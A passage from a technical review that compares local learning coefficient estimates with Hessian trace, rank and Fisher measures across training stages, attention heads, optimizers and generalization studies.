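| Stage 4 to 5 | Nothing major; training converges | Keeps rising, while λ̂ mostly levels off |

### The boundary the trace does not show

λ̂ falls during stage 3, from about step 6,500 to step 8,500, and the trace does not distinguish this period from stage 2. But the LLC does not show stage 3 reliably either. Wang and colleagues trained the network from three more random seeds, and in some of these runs λ̂ for the whole network never fell, so there was no separate stage 3.

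The dip also depends on how they measured it. When they later raised the sampling strength nβ from 23 to 30 and estimated λ̂ on other kinds of text, the dip flattened on some datasets and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on others. They think the change in nβ is more likely to be the cause than the change in text. The trace's failure to show this boundary is therefore weak evidence against the trace.

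The evidence of a change here is firmer in individual heads. In all the runs, λ̂ for the multigram heads began to fall after stage 2. The traces of the first-layer multigram heads also all peaked near the end of stage 2 or stage 3. So curvature does change around this time, but the change is hard to see in the total for the whole network.

### Why the trace might keep rising

In stage 5 the trace keeps rising while λ̂ mostly levels off. A falling learning rate can cause a late rise in curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable in a direction whose curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, and training often pushes the top eigenvalue up to that limit, which rises as the learning rate falls. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude that learning-rate decay makes pretrained language models sharper, although they say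 there is no definitive proof that these models follow the same pattern as plain gradient descent. Whether this explains the rise in stage 5 depends on that run's learning-rate schedule.

Whatever the cause, λ̂ would hardly move if the late rise came from directions already far above the sampler's cutoff.

### Measuring one head at a time

Wang and colleagues compute a weight-refined LLC by treating the loss as a function of one head's weights and holding all other weights fixed, so the sampler moves only that head's weights. The matching Hessian trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each of those weights.

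The traces of separate parts add up to the trace of the whole network, but their LLCs need not add up. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of the loss (u + v)². Its learning coefficient is 1/2 whether both parameters vary or only one does, because the loss depends only on their sum. The second derivative with respect to each parameter is 2, so the trace is 4. They also prove that, for any quadratic loss, an ideal sampler's estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members. In Pythia-1B, a larger language model, the joint estimate for the eight first-layer heads was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates.

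Holding weights fixed can also create degeneracy that the whole network does not have. In another of their examples, the loss (y + x²)² has a learning coefficient of 1/2. If y is fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4 and a Hessian of zero at its minimum. A single head's LLC could therefore differ from half its Hessian rank even where the whole network's does not.

### Which heads each measure tells apart

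Wang and colleagues ran clustering algorithms on the heads' λ̂ curves, and the clusters matched the head types they had identified from the heads' behavior. They chose the number of clusters after looking at the results, which gave them some freedom to find a match. But clusters fitted to the first run also sorted most heads correctly in the three other runs. In the second layer, multigram heads with a higher λ̂ had memorized more phrases, which supports reading λ̂ as a measure of complexity.

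The Hessian trace separates some of the same groups. In the first layer, the current-token head stands out for the size of its trace. The traces of the two previous-token heads plateau until the induction heads are reading most strongly from them. The separation is less clear in the second layer. The trace of one induction head, 1:7, peaks later than those of the other heads, but the trace of the second induction head, 1:6, looks much like those of the multigram heads.

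Turning points are also harder to locate in the trace curves, because several heads have noisy plateaus where their λ̂ curves have clear peaks. Head 1:6 has two peaks in its trace, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second was a real turning point, the end of a plateau or noise. In individual heads, rises and falls in λ̂ matched those in the trace during stages 1, 2 and 5, but less reliably in stages 3 and 4, when the previous-token and induction heads form.

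By the end of training, the two measures rank the heads in a similar order, and so does resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text to see how much the loss rises. All 16 heads have the same number of parameters, so differences in size can't explain the agreement. In Ji and colleagues' larger model, a sampled LLC estimate had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each component. Size may explain part of that correlation, because the feed-forward blocks have 16 times as many parameters as the heads. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets.

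The LLC may have given a clearer picture partly because Wang and colleagues clustered only the LLC curves. Running the same algorithms on the trace curves would have shown how much of the difference came from the measures and how much from the reader's interpretation.

The LLC's advantage was strongest when the loss was evaluated on computer code from GitHub. The two induction heads have nearly the same final λ̂ on general text, but on code λ̂ is clearly higher for 1:6 than for 1:7 and peaks several thousand steps later. Ablations supported both findings. Head 1:6 mattered more for repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, and each head's contribution to in-context learning developed at about the time its λ̂ peaked.

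The Hessian trace on code showed none of this. It was noisy and did not mark most stage boundaries. However, some earlier runs that used less computation gave smoother curves, so Wang and colleagues suspect a problem with their method and call the result inconclusive.

### The Fisher trace

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes in a model's parameters alter its predicted probabilities. It equals the Hessian of the population loss when the data follow the model's own distribution, so Wang and colleagues had the network generate text at each checkpoint and estimated the Hessian trace on that text. They did this only for the whole network.

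The resulting curve had largely the same shape as the ordinary Hessian trace. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues that cancel positive ones in the trace. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the two curves would probably have differed more if cancellation had shaped the Hessian curve.

The Fisher curve was also noisier, which Wang and colleagues attribute to generating new text at every checkpoint. But they also averaged it over fewer random vectors (5, compared with 50 for the Hessian trace) and fewer text samples (30, compared with 100). Using a tenth as many vectors makes the random error from the vectors about three times as large. With equal computation, the Fisher trace might be no noisier than the Hessian trace.

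### Why the rank results were inconclusive

In theory the rank is the most relevant of the three Hessian measures, but its results were the least usable. Wang and colleagues used two kinds of threshold in their polynomial estimate of the rank.

| | Fixed method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 500 | 7% of the largest eigenvalue |
| Range where the polynomial is accurate | −1,000 to 6,000 | 1.2 times the largest eigenvalue, in both directions |
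| Estimated rank over training | Barely changes early, then somewhat resembles the trace | No interpretable pattern |

The two methods can disagree even without numerical error. Suppose the largest eigenvalue rises from 1,000 to 5,000 and all the others stay the same. The count above the fixed threshold does not change. The adaptive threshold rises from 70 to 350, so every eigenvalue between those values drops out of the adaptive count.

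Both curves varied little compared with their overall size. This may be partly because of the polynomial, which should be exactly 0 for eigenvalues close to zero. Nearly all of the network's three million eigenvalues are probably in that range, so if the polynomial were 0.001 there instead, they would add about 3,000 to the estimated rank. Wang and colleagues also used only three text samples and one random vector.

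They call the results inconclusive because the estimates depended heavily on the settings and did not show stage boundaries that other methods had found. The second reason makes the comparison one-sided, because if missing the expected stages means that the rank estimate is faulty, no result from it could have counted against the stages. Wang and colleagues suggest a fairer test, using a network that develops in stages but is small enough for its eigenvalues to be computed exactly.

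### Is the agreement built into the estimates?

Wang and colleagues call any agreement between λ̂ and the trace non-trivial because the two methods are so different, but different methods can measure the same property.

At their sampler settings, each direction with an eigenvalue well below the cutoff of about 6.7 adds about 0.075 times as much to λ̂ as it adds to the trace. If most of the curvature were in such directions, λ̂ and the trace would rise and fall together whatever the network was learning, and would rank its heads in the same order.

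The size of the eigenvalues therefore matters. The largest one that Wang and colleagues report, about 5,000, is far above the cutoff, but it may not be on the same scale as the loss in their sampler. That loss is an average over the 1,023 predictions in each text, and they do not say whether they computed the Hessian from the same average or from a sum.

| Loss behind the reported eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue on the sampler's scale | Relation between λ̂ and the trace |
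|---|---|---|
| Average per prediction | 5,000, or 750 times the cutoff | The steepest directions can dominate the trace but barely affect λ̂ |
| Sum over each text | 4.9, below the cutoff | λ̂ is between 58% and 100% of 0.075 times the trace |

The second row assumes a quadratic loss with no negative eigenvalues. If the loss was a sum, most of the agreement follows from how the two quantities are defined. The agreement is more informative if the loss was an average, because the trace and λ̂ would then depend on different parts of the spectrum, which would have had to change together.

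The sampler's behavior somewhat supports the sum. On a quadratic loss, an eigenvalue of 5,000 would have made the sampler's walk diverge, but one of 4.9 would not.

The trace's late rise provides another check. If the loss was a sum, the trace could grow by at most about 73% while λ̂ stayed level. A larger rise in stage 5 would mean that either the loss was not a sum or the quadratic formula does not hold.

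### Separating curvature from higher-order terms in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues directly measured how much of an LLC estimate comes from curvature. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Its 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks. The task was to close nested brackets, and the loss was the distance between the original predictions and those of the altered network. With this loss, the checkpoint is an exact minimum and the Hessian is the Fisher matrix.

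They estimated the eigenvalues for each component and put them into the quadratic formula. They also drew samples close to the checkpoint, where the predictions hardly changed, and measured how far the loss departed from a quadratic. At the strongest setting they sampled this way, higher-order terms typically made up 0.032% of the estimate, and less than 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. Close to these checkpoints, then, an accurate LLC estimate adds almost no information about degeneracy beyond what the Hessian provides.

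At that setting, the samples spread by about 1% of a typical weight. When the spread was 40% of a typical weight, the higher-order share reached 9.5%. An estimate made with a larger spread can therefore reflect more than curvature, but it also describes networks that behave less like the original.

With the eigenvalues of Pythia-1B, the quadratic formula gave a λ̂ proportional to the trace only at low sampling strength. At higher strengths, λ̂ became a soft count of the steeper directions. This count never leveled off because the eigenvalues had no gap between large and small.

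The count distinguished components better than the trace did. Ji and colleagues compared changes in each measure between neighboring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing a component, using median rank correlations adjusted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For the count, they also adjusted for the trace.

| Measure | Effect of removing the same component | Median effect across all components |
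|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count at high sampling strength | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The trace mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model, whereas the count was more specific to each component. This may help explain, without invoking higher-order degeneracy, why λ̂ separated the heads of the small language model more clearly than the trace did. But the count did poorly on the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, with a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.56 for the trace, because their effects grew along steep directions that were already counted.

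A component's curvature depends on the rest of the network as well as on its own weights. Ji and colleagues attributed a late-training rise in Pythia-1B's Fisher traces to earlier layers, which had changed the components' inputs. The changes in a component's own weights would typically have lowered its trace. A rise in a head's trace, or in a λ̂ that depends on the same curvature, therefore doesn't prove that the head itself has developed.

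**Size of the weights**

Changing the unit of distance can even reverse the trend in the trace. The table shows half the Fisher trace of the third layer's feed-forward block, with distances measured in two ways.

| Training step | Relative to the weights' final size | Relative to their current size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 32,000 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
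| 143,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

From start to finish, the trace falls by 82% by the first measure and quadruples by the second. Wang and colleagues did not adjust for the current size of the weights, either in the Hessian or in the spring that holds the sampler near the checkpoint. Growth in the weights would therefore tend to push both of their measures in the same direction, so the two could also agree for this reason, without any change in what the network computes.

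### When the sampler travels too far

However, λ̂ does not always agree with the trace. Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary SGLD on every component of Pythia-1B, with much weaker localization than Wang and colleagues used. Over training, λ̂ had an adjusted rank correlation of −0.07 with the Fisher trace. Its correlation with the size of the higher-order terms was 0.50.

These estimates are hard to interpret as learning coefficients. The sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. In about 90% of cases, the loss was still rising when the chains ended. The sampler and the Fisher measurements also used different losses, which could have weakened the correlation.

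The small language model's sampler may have had the same problem. With γ = 200, it moves each weight by about 0.07 along flat directions. In Pythia-1B, random noise alone would move a head's weights by about 0.06 over a chain of 160 steps. Narrower networks usually have larger weights, so the small model's weights are probably larger and the same movement may have disturbed it less. Wang and colleagues do not report how far their samples changed the network's predictions. If the changes were small, much of the agreement between λ̂ and the trace follows from the quadratic formula. If they were large, the agreement is more surprising, but λ̂ then describes the loss some distance from the trained network and may be a poor estimate of its exact learning coefficient.

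## Do they order solutions from different optimizers the same way?

Two optimizers can train the same network on the same data and arrive at different minima. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the only published comparison that measured both the estimated LLC and the Hessian trace on such networks. The two measures ranked the optimizers the same way, with both higher after natural gradient descent (NGD) than after stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Within a training run, however, the LLC leveled off while the trace kept falling. The paper doesn't report comparing the optimizers at equal training loss, so part of the difference between them may come from how far each had trained.

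### The natural gradient step

SGD changes the parameters by −ρ·∇L at each step, where ρ is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient on a batch of examples. NGD changes them by −ρ·F⁻¹∇L, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Multiplying by F⁻¹ divides the gradient along each eigenvector of F by the corresponding eigenvalue. This shrinks steps in directions where a small parameter change alters the predictions a lot, and enlarges steps where it hardly alters them.

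An eigenvalue near zero would make the step enormous, so Saghir and colleagues replace F with F + κI, where I is the identity matrix and κ is the smoothing constant:

κ = α · max(trace of F, ε) / d

Unless the trace of F is below the floor ε, κ is α times the average eigenvalue. When κ is far larger than every eigenvalue, NGD becomes SGD with a learning rate of ρ/κ.

Near a well-fitted minimum, F is close to the Hessian, and the gradient along a direction with eigenvalue h is h times the distance to the minimum in that direction. One SGD step removes a fraction ρh of that distance, and one NGD step removes a fraction ρh/(h + κ). The table shows both fractions for ρ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01.

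| Eigenvalue h | Distance removed by one SGD step | Distance removed by one NGD step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.91% |
| 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.091% |

SGD converges quickly in the steep directions and barely moves in the flat ones. NGD moves at nearly the same rate in every direction whose curvature is well above κ. Saghir and colleagues expected NGD's long steps in flat directions to carry it out of highly degenerate regions, and therefore to solutions with a higher λ.

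### Same order, different courses

They trained fully connected networks of several widths and depths, and convolutional networks based on LeNet-5, an early image classifier. The data were MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they estimated the LLC with SGLD and the Hessian trace with Hutchinson's method. They used 10,000 random vectors for the trace, so noise from the choice of vectors should be small.

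λ̂ was higher for NGD across a range of widths, in networks with one hidden layer and with two. When they followed both measures over training, NGD also had the higher trace. But λ̂ reached a plateau under both optimizers, and the trace continued to fall.

The quadratic formula for λ̂ can produce this combination. Suppose SGD finds a solution with 20 curved directions, NGD finds one with 40, and every nonzero eigenvalue falls from 50 to 5 as training continues. The table gives λ̂ for weak localization (cutoff γ/(nβ) = 0.1) and strong localization (cutoff 1,000).

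| Network | Trace | λ̂, weak localization | λ̂, strong localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, early | 1,000 | 9.98 | 0.48 |
| SGD, late | 100 | 9.80 | 0.05 |
| NGD, early | 2,000 | 19.96 | 0.95 |
| NGD, late | 200 | 19.61 | 0.10 |

Both λ̂ and the trace are higher for NGD at each stage, whether localization is strong or weak. λ̂ falls with the trace under strong localization, but under weak localization it hardly changes while the trace drops by 90%. Saghir and colleagues' results resemble the weak case. If they kept the sampler settings fixed, their λ̂ was not just a rescaled trace, though it could still have been a function of the Hessian.

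The Hessian trace should shrink as a classifier grows more confident. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the score stays equally sensitive to the weights, most of the trace disappears without any direction becoming exactly flat.

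The trace and λ̂ agree on the order, but they could have disagreed, since a few large eigenvalues can give one network the higher trace while many small ones give the other the higher λ̂. Stability may also have helped NGD reach a higher trace. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent becomes unstable in directions with curvature above 200. The corresponding quantity for NGD is h/(h + κ), which is always below 1, so in this approximation stability doesn't limit its curvature. Saghir and colleagues give no top eigenvalues, so it is unclear whether SGD ever came near its limit.

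The two measures sometimes move together within a run. When Saghir and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST long enough for validation loss to start rising, λ̂ and the trace both increased steadily under both optimizers. They suggest that the networks were using more dimensions to fit noise in the data. New curved directions would raise both measures, whereas growing confidence in predictions mainly lowers the trace.

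### Less smoothing, and switching late

If F⁻¹ causes the higher λ̂, then more smoothing should bring NGD closer to SGD. Saghir and colleagues found that λ̂ fell as they raised α or ε. The floor ε has no effect until it exceeds the trace of F, so the values of ε that lowered λ̂ must have been far above the 10⁻¹⁰ they used elsewhere. But a larger κ also shortens every step, most of all in flat directions, so unless the learning rate rises to compensate, a heavily smoothed network has also trained less.

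Saghir and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units using SGD until λ̂ had stabilized, then continued from the same weights with either SGD or NGD. λ̂ often rose after the switch to NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. In some runs λ̂ behaved similarly under both optimizers, which they attribute to a low NGD learning rate. On MNIST, a higher NGD learning rate made λ̂ rise faster and level off at a higher value.

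Step size alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. On Fashion-MNIST, the average length of an update changed little after the switch, but λ̂ still rose. As a control, Saghir and colleagues raised the SGD learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, and λ̂ did not increase. They conclude that F⁻¹ steers the network away from degenerate minima. This is plausible, but an NGD update moves further in flat directions than an SGD update of the same length, and total length doesn't measure that difference.

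The control run also makes it hard to say that NGD "escaped" a degenerate minimum. After the learning rate increased, training and validation loss both fell sharply, so SGD had still been well short of a minimum, even though λ̂ looked stable. But the loss fell without raising λ̂, which counts against the idea that any further training would have had the same effect as NGD.

Saghir and colleagues show only λ̂ for the smoothing and switching tests. Whether the trace would have risen too is unknown.

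### How far to trust the order

These are small networks on two easy datasets. Saghir and colleagues report that the difference in λ̂ is extremely statistically significant, but a significance test can't detect a bias that affects every run in the same direction, and several such biases are possible here.

**Unequal progress** is the most serious problem. λ̂ tends to rise as a network learns more of its task, so an optimizer that fits the data faster can produce a higher λ̂ at a given epoch even if it has no bias toward less degenerate solutions. Unequal progress could also reverse the trace's ranking of the optimizers. In the example above, the late NGD network has a lower trace than the early SGD network but a higher λ̂. Comparing the networks at several matched values of training loss would address both problems.

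If the loss still has a slope at the checkpoint, this can also lower λ̂ without directly affecting the trace. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026), for example, a network trained with Adam to solve a heat equation had small and sometimes negative values of λ̂ early on. λ̂ later settled near 9.5 for all three batch sizes and both learning rates tested, but took more steps to do so at the lower learning rate. An early comparison of the two learning rates would therefore have shown a difference in λ̂ that later vanished.

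The sampler settings matter because the solutions differ in curvature. Saghir and colleagues don't report γ, the step size or the chain length, and they give β as log n instead of the standard 1/log n. This is probably a misprint, but with 60,000 training images the two values differ by a factor of 121. Using the same settings for every network can also distort the comparison, because a finite step size inflates the contribution of steep directions. A step size that inflates a direction's contribution by a third in one network doubles the contribution of a direction about twice as steep in another. The network with the higher trace could therefore get a higher λ̂ for purely numerical reasons.

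Barajas-Solano reduced the assumed noise level from 1 to 0.1, which multiplies the loss by 100 and so lowers the sampler's cutoff a hundredfold. λ̂ became only slightly larger, as it would if few eigenvalues lay between the old and new cutoffs. The same check would have helped here, because the order of the solutions would be much more convincing if it did not change.

If the optimizers produced weights of different sizes, this difference alone could have made the two measures agree, as it could have in the small language model.

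### Adam, Muon and other optimizers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use both λ̂ and either the Hessian trace or top eigenvalue to compare Adam, Muon or sharpness-aware minimization, or to compare a range of learning rates or batch sizes, though existing work covers parts of this.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, estimated the LLC of fully connected networks trained on MNIST with many combinations of settings. The final λ̂ averaged 12.5 for SGD and 3.1 for Adam. They note that Adam can be viewed as an approximate natural gradient method, since it rescales the gradient using a rough diagonal estimate of F. On that view, their result is opposite in direction to Saghir and colleagues' result.

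This evidence is too weak to overturn the earlier conclusion. The standard deviations were 11.8 and 5.8, at least about as large as the means, and the Adam networks had lower average test accuracy (90.4%, against 94.1%), so they had probably learned less. The sampler ran a single chain of 400 steps with no burn-in, although at its step size and γ the samples need about 1,000 steps to spread out along flat directions. For SGD, λ̂ correlated little with the learning rate but varied with batch size, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute to the estimator's own sensitivity.

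The closest recent work is Shirodkar's comparison of λ̂ with effective dimension. It includes the optimizer Muon, which rebalances the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. The table gives medians over three seeds for the attention layers.

| Optimizer | λ̂ | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, matched settings | 634 | 198 |
| SGD | 624 | 191 |
| AdamW | 352 | 140 |
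| Muon | 175 | 22 |
| Muon with weight decay | 146 | 14 |

The optimizers fall in the same order in both columns. A modified version of Adam, left out of the table, is an exception. It had the highest effective dimension of the seven variants tested but only the fourth-highest λ̂. In the feed-forward layers, where SGD's λ̂ was far above AdamW's, both measures were again highest for SGD, followed by AdamW and then Muon. But adding weight decay to Muon moved the measures in opposite directions, raising λ̂ from 17 to 27 and lowering the effective dimension from 9 to 6. The quadratic formula already predicts the broad agreement between λ̂ and effective dimension, and that agreement is little evidence of how λ̂ would compare with the trace or the top eigenvalue.

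Other studies vary the training settings but compare only the learning coefficient or only the Hessian across them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* finds a lower peak in λ̂ at higher learning rates, but shows the trace at only one learning rate. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) follows the leading Hessian eigenvectors under SGD and Adam while varying batch size and learning rate. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) examines curvature in GPT-2, a language model, over 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SGD and 36 combinations of settings for AdamW. Estimating the LLC for networks like these would supply much of the missing comparison.

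Sharpness-aware minimization would be an especially useful case. It favors weights whose loss stays low after a small step in the direction that raises it most, so it acts mainly on the steepest curvature. With a cutoff of 0.1, reducing five eigenvalues from 100 to 20 would lower the trace by 400 but λ̂ by only 0.01. If λ̂ also fell substantially, either the method had flattened many gentler directions too or the estimate depended on more than the Hessian.

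## Which predicts generalization better?

No published study appears to have tested the LLC and the Hessian measures as predictors of the generalization gap on the same set of networks. In separate work, training choices that improve an image classifier's test accuracy also lower its λ̂, but nobody has reported how closely λ̂ follows the gap from one network to the next. Researchers have tested the Hessian trace and top eigenvalue more directly, and both often rank networks in the wrong order. The average rise in loss under large random perturbations, which is closely related to the LLC estimator, does much better.

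### What a fair test needs

A fair test would train many networks to the same training loss, estimate the LLC and the Hessian measures for each, and check how well each measure ranks the networks by generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues used this kind of ranking in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) to compare more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs where the network with the higher measure has the larger gap, minus the share where it has the smaller gap. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

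A measure can score well on a pooled set of networks even if it fails when one particular setting varies. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives the example of a measure that ranks networks well when they differ in learning rate but at random when they differ in batch size. Jiang and colleagues therefore also used a "granulated" score, which averages the correlations found by varying one setting at a time (*Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). A measure can also work within each setting but not across them, so a fair test needs both scores.

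Comparing networks at equal training loss matters because sharpness depends on how far training has gone. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), several sharpness statistics had rank correlations with training loss of 0.82 to 0.97 in magnitude across networks trained with different optimizers. Training loss had a correlation of about −0.5 with the generalization gap. A sharpness measure could therefore appear to predict the gap, or to predict it in the wrong direction, only because it reflects training loss. At equal training loss, ranking networks by gap also gives the same order as ranking them by test loss.

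The gaps must also differ by more than measurement noise. The same paper found no correlation between sharpness and the gap across 20 ResNet-20 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. But the classifiers' test errors had a standard deviation of 16 images out of 10,000, while random selection of test images alone gives one network's error a standard deviation of 26. With 20 networks, a true correlation of 0.6 would also go undetected one time in five.

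### Training choices that lower λ̂

The main evidence for the LLC comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and varied one setting at a time, using five random seeds for each value.

| Setting varied | Range | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
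| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The learning-rate and batch-size results held when they repeated the experiments with momentum of 0.9. A stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, also lowered λ̂. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished the networks as λ̂ did. They plot λ̂ and accuracy but do not calculate a correlation between λ̂ and the generalization gap.

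The three main experiments are less independent than they look, because each varies a setting that changes how noisy SGD is. A rough measure of that noise, learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum)), varies by a factor of 40 in the first experiment, 64 in the second and 10 in the third.

When a single setting changes both λ̂ and accuracy, anything else it changes will correlate with accuracy too. In the batch-size experiment, every network trained for the same number of steps, so the number of passes through the data rose from 32 with the smallest batches to 2,048 with the largest. Counting passes would rank these networks as well as λ̂ does, but it would predict generalization poorly elsewhere. To show that λ̂ predicts the generalization gap, an experiment would need networks whose gaps differ for several unrelated reasons.

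The Hessian might have ranked the networks the same way. Gradient descent's stability limit on curvature, 2 divided by the learning rate, falls from 400 to 10 as the learning rate rises across the tested range. Varying momentum would be a better test, because more momentum raises the limit, from 40 to 76 at the settings in the table. If the top eigenvalue rose with momentum while λ̂ fell and accuracy improved, that would be evidence that the LLC predicts generalization better.

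The size of the weights could also have affected λ̂. ResNet18 normalizes its activations, so doubling the weights of most layers leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature by four. Larger SGD steps tend to increase the size of these weights, which would lower λ̂ at a fixed localization strength even if the function stayed the same. The L2 experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the penalty shrinks the weights and should have raised λ̂.

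*Compressibility Measures Complexity* instead uses these results as a "sanity check" on the estimator, since λ̂ changes in the direction one would expect of a complexity measure. This is reasonable, but if one validates λ̂ by assuming that better-generalizing networks are simpler, the same experiments can't also be evidence that simpler networks generalize better.

### What theory guarantees for one trained network

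Watanabe's λ/n law applies to Bayesian prediction, and a small example shows how much depends on averaging over many parameter settings.

Suppose n measurements have a true mean of zero and noise of variance 1. One model estimates the mean as w and another as w³. With half the squared error as the loss, the excess loss is ½w² in the first model and ½w⁶ in the second, so λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/6 for the second. Bayesian prediction has an expected excess test loss of about 1/(2n) in the first model and a third of that in the second, because much of the second posterior lies where w³ is almost zero. But minimizing the training loss makes both models predict the sample average, so both have an expected excess test loss of 1/(2n) and an expected gap between test and training loss of 1/n, even though one λ is three times the other.

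Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound that does apply to a single trained network. Let w₀ be a parameter setting with the lowest possible population loss. For every w within a small distance δ of w₀,

population loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)). Here λ is the learning coefficient at w₀, B is the largest loss on any example near w₀, and L limits how fast the loss on an example can change along the curved directions. C is another constant, and η is a margin that one can choose.

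The bound rests on four assumptions:

- Some setting of the network's parameters predicts as well as any function could.
- The loss is analytic, which excludes networks of rectified linear units.
- At the best parameter settings, the gradient varies between examples by no more than a constant times the Hessian. The usual log loss satisfies this.
- The trained network lies within δ of w₀, which is a minimizer of the population loss and not just of the training loss.

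The last assumption is the hardest to check, and the term Cδ² does not shrink with more data. The bound is also too loose to predict numerical values. With L = B = 1, λ = 10 and 50,000 examples, the term containing λ is 1.92, although no loss near w₀ exceeds 1. That term falls below 1 only with more than about 184,000 examples.

The constants and the radius can differ between minimizers, so a smaller λ doesn't guarantee a smaller bound. Replacing 2λ with the Hessian's rank, as in the covering-number theorem, gives a bound that is at least as tight.

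### Sharpness at two scales

Cheng and colleagues came much closer to a fair test, although they did not include the LLC. They trained 590 image classifiers in 12 combinations of architecture, optimizer and dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept the 455 networks with a training loss of at most 0.01.

Their four sharpness measures all allow for the size of the weights. Two come from the **adaptive Hessian**, which multiplies the entry for parameters i and j by |wᵢ|·|wⱼ|. This makes its trace and top eigenvalue immune to rescaling between layers. The other two are **finite-scale** versions, which perturb the weights by a substantial amount and measure the change in loss. The finite-scale trace is

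(average of L(w + σ·|w|·δ) − L(w)) / σ²

where δ is now a separate standard Gaussian number for each weight. At σ = 0.5, the setting for their main results, a typical weight moves by half its own size. The finite-scale top eigenvalue comes from a search for the direction in which equal steps forward and back raise the loss most.

They also used four complexity measures. The parameter norm is the size of the weights, and the function norm is the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of examples. The path norm combines the products of weights along every path from input to output, and the spectral norm product multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a signal.

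Cheng and colleagues report the share of pairs that each measure orders incorrectly. The values below are Kendall's correlations, calculated as one minus twice that share. The vision transformers (ViTs) trained with AdamW, and the other networks trained with SGD.

| Network | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Finite-scale trace | Finite-scale top eigenvalue | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
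| VGG13 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18, no normalization | −0.27 | −0.19 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| VGG13, no normalization | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| WideResNet | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| ViT | −0.70 | −0.55 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| WideResNet, no normalization | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| ViT, no normalization | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

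The ordinary trace and top eigenvalue are poor predictors, tending to rank the networks backwards in six of the eight settings. The finite-scale trace has a positive correlation in every setting, though it is close to zero for the WideResNet without normalization. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the finite-scale trace would be half the ordinary trace at every σ and would give the same ranking. Its advantage must therefore come from non-quadratic behavior of the loss, which the Hessian does not capture.

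Sharpness predicted generalization better when combined with complexity. Cheng and colleagues took the pairs in which one network was lower on both measures and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. For VGG13, the finite-scale trace alone misordered 21.2% of pairs and the function norm alone misordered 24.1%. If these errors were independent, about 7.9% of the pairs on which the two measures agree would be misordered. The actual figure was 2.8%, so the measures seem to tend to misorder different pairs.

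The combination also ordered most such pairs correctly in a pool of 309 networks from four architectures and two optimizers, with 6.6% in the wrong order. Replacing the function norm with the parameter norm raised this to 27.0%. For the WideResNet without normalization, even the finite-scale trace and function norm together misordered 31.3%.

### Why a confident network can look flat

The negative correlations probably arise because Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, which depends on a network's confidence as well as its accuracy. Networks with a training loss below 0.01 can still differ greatly in confidence.

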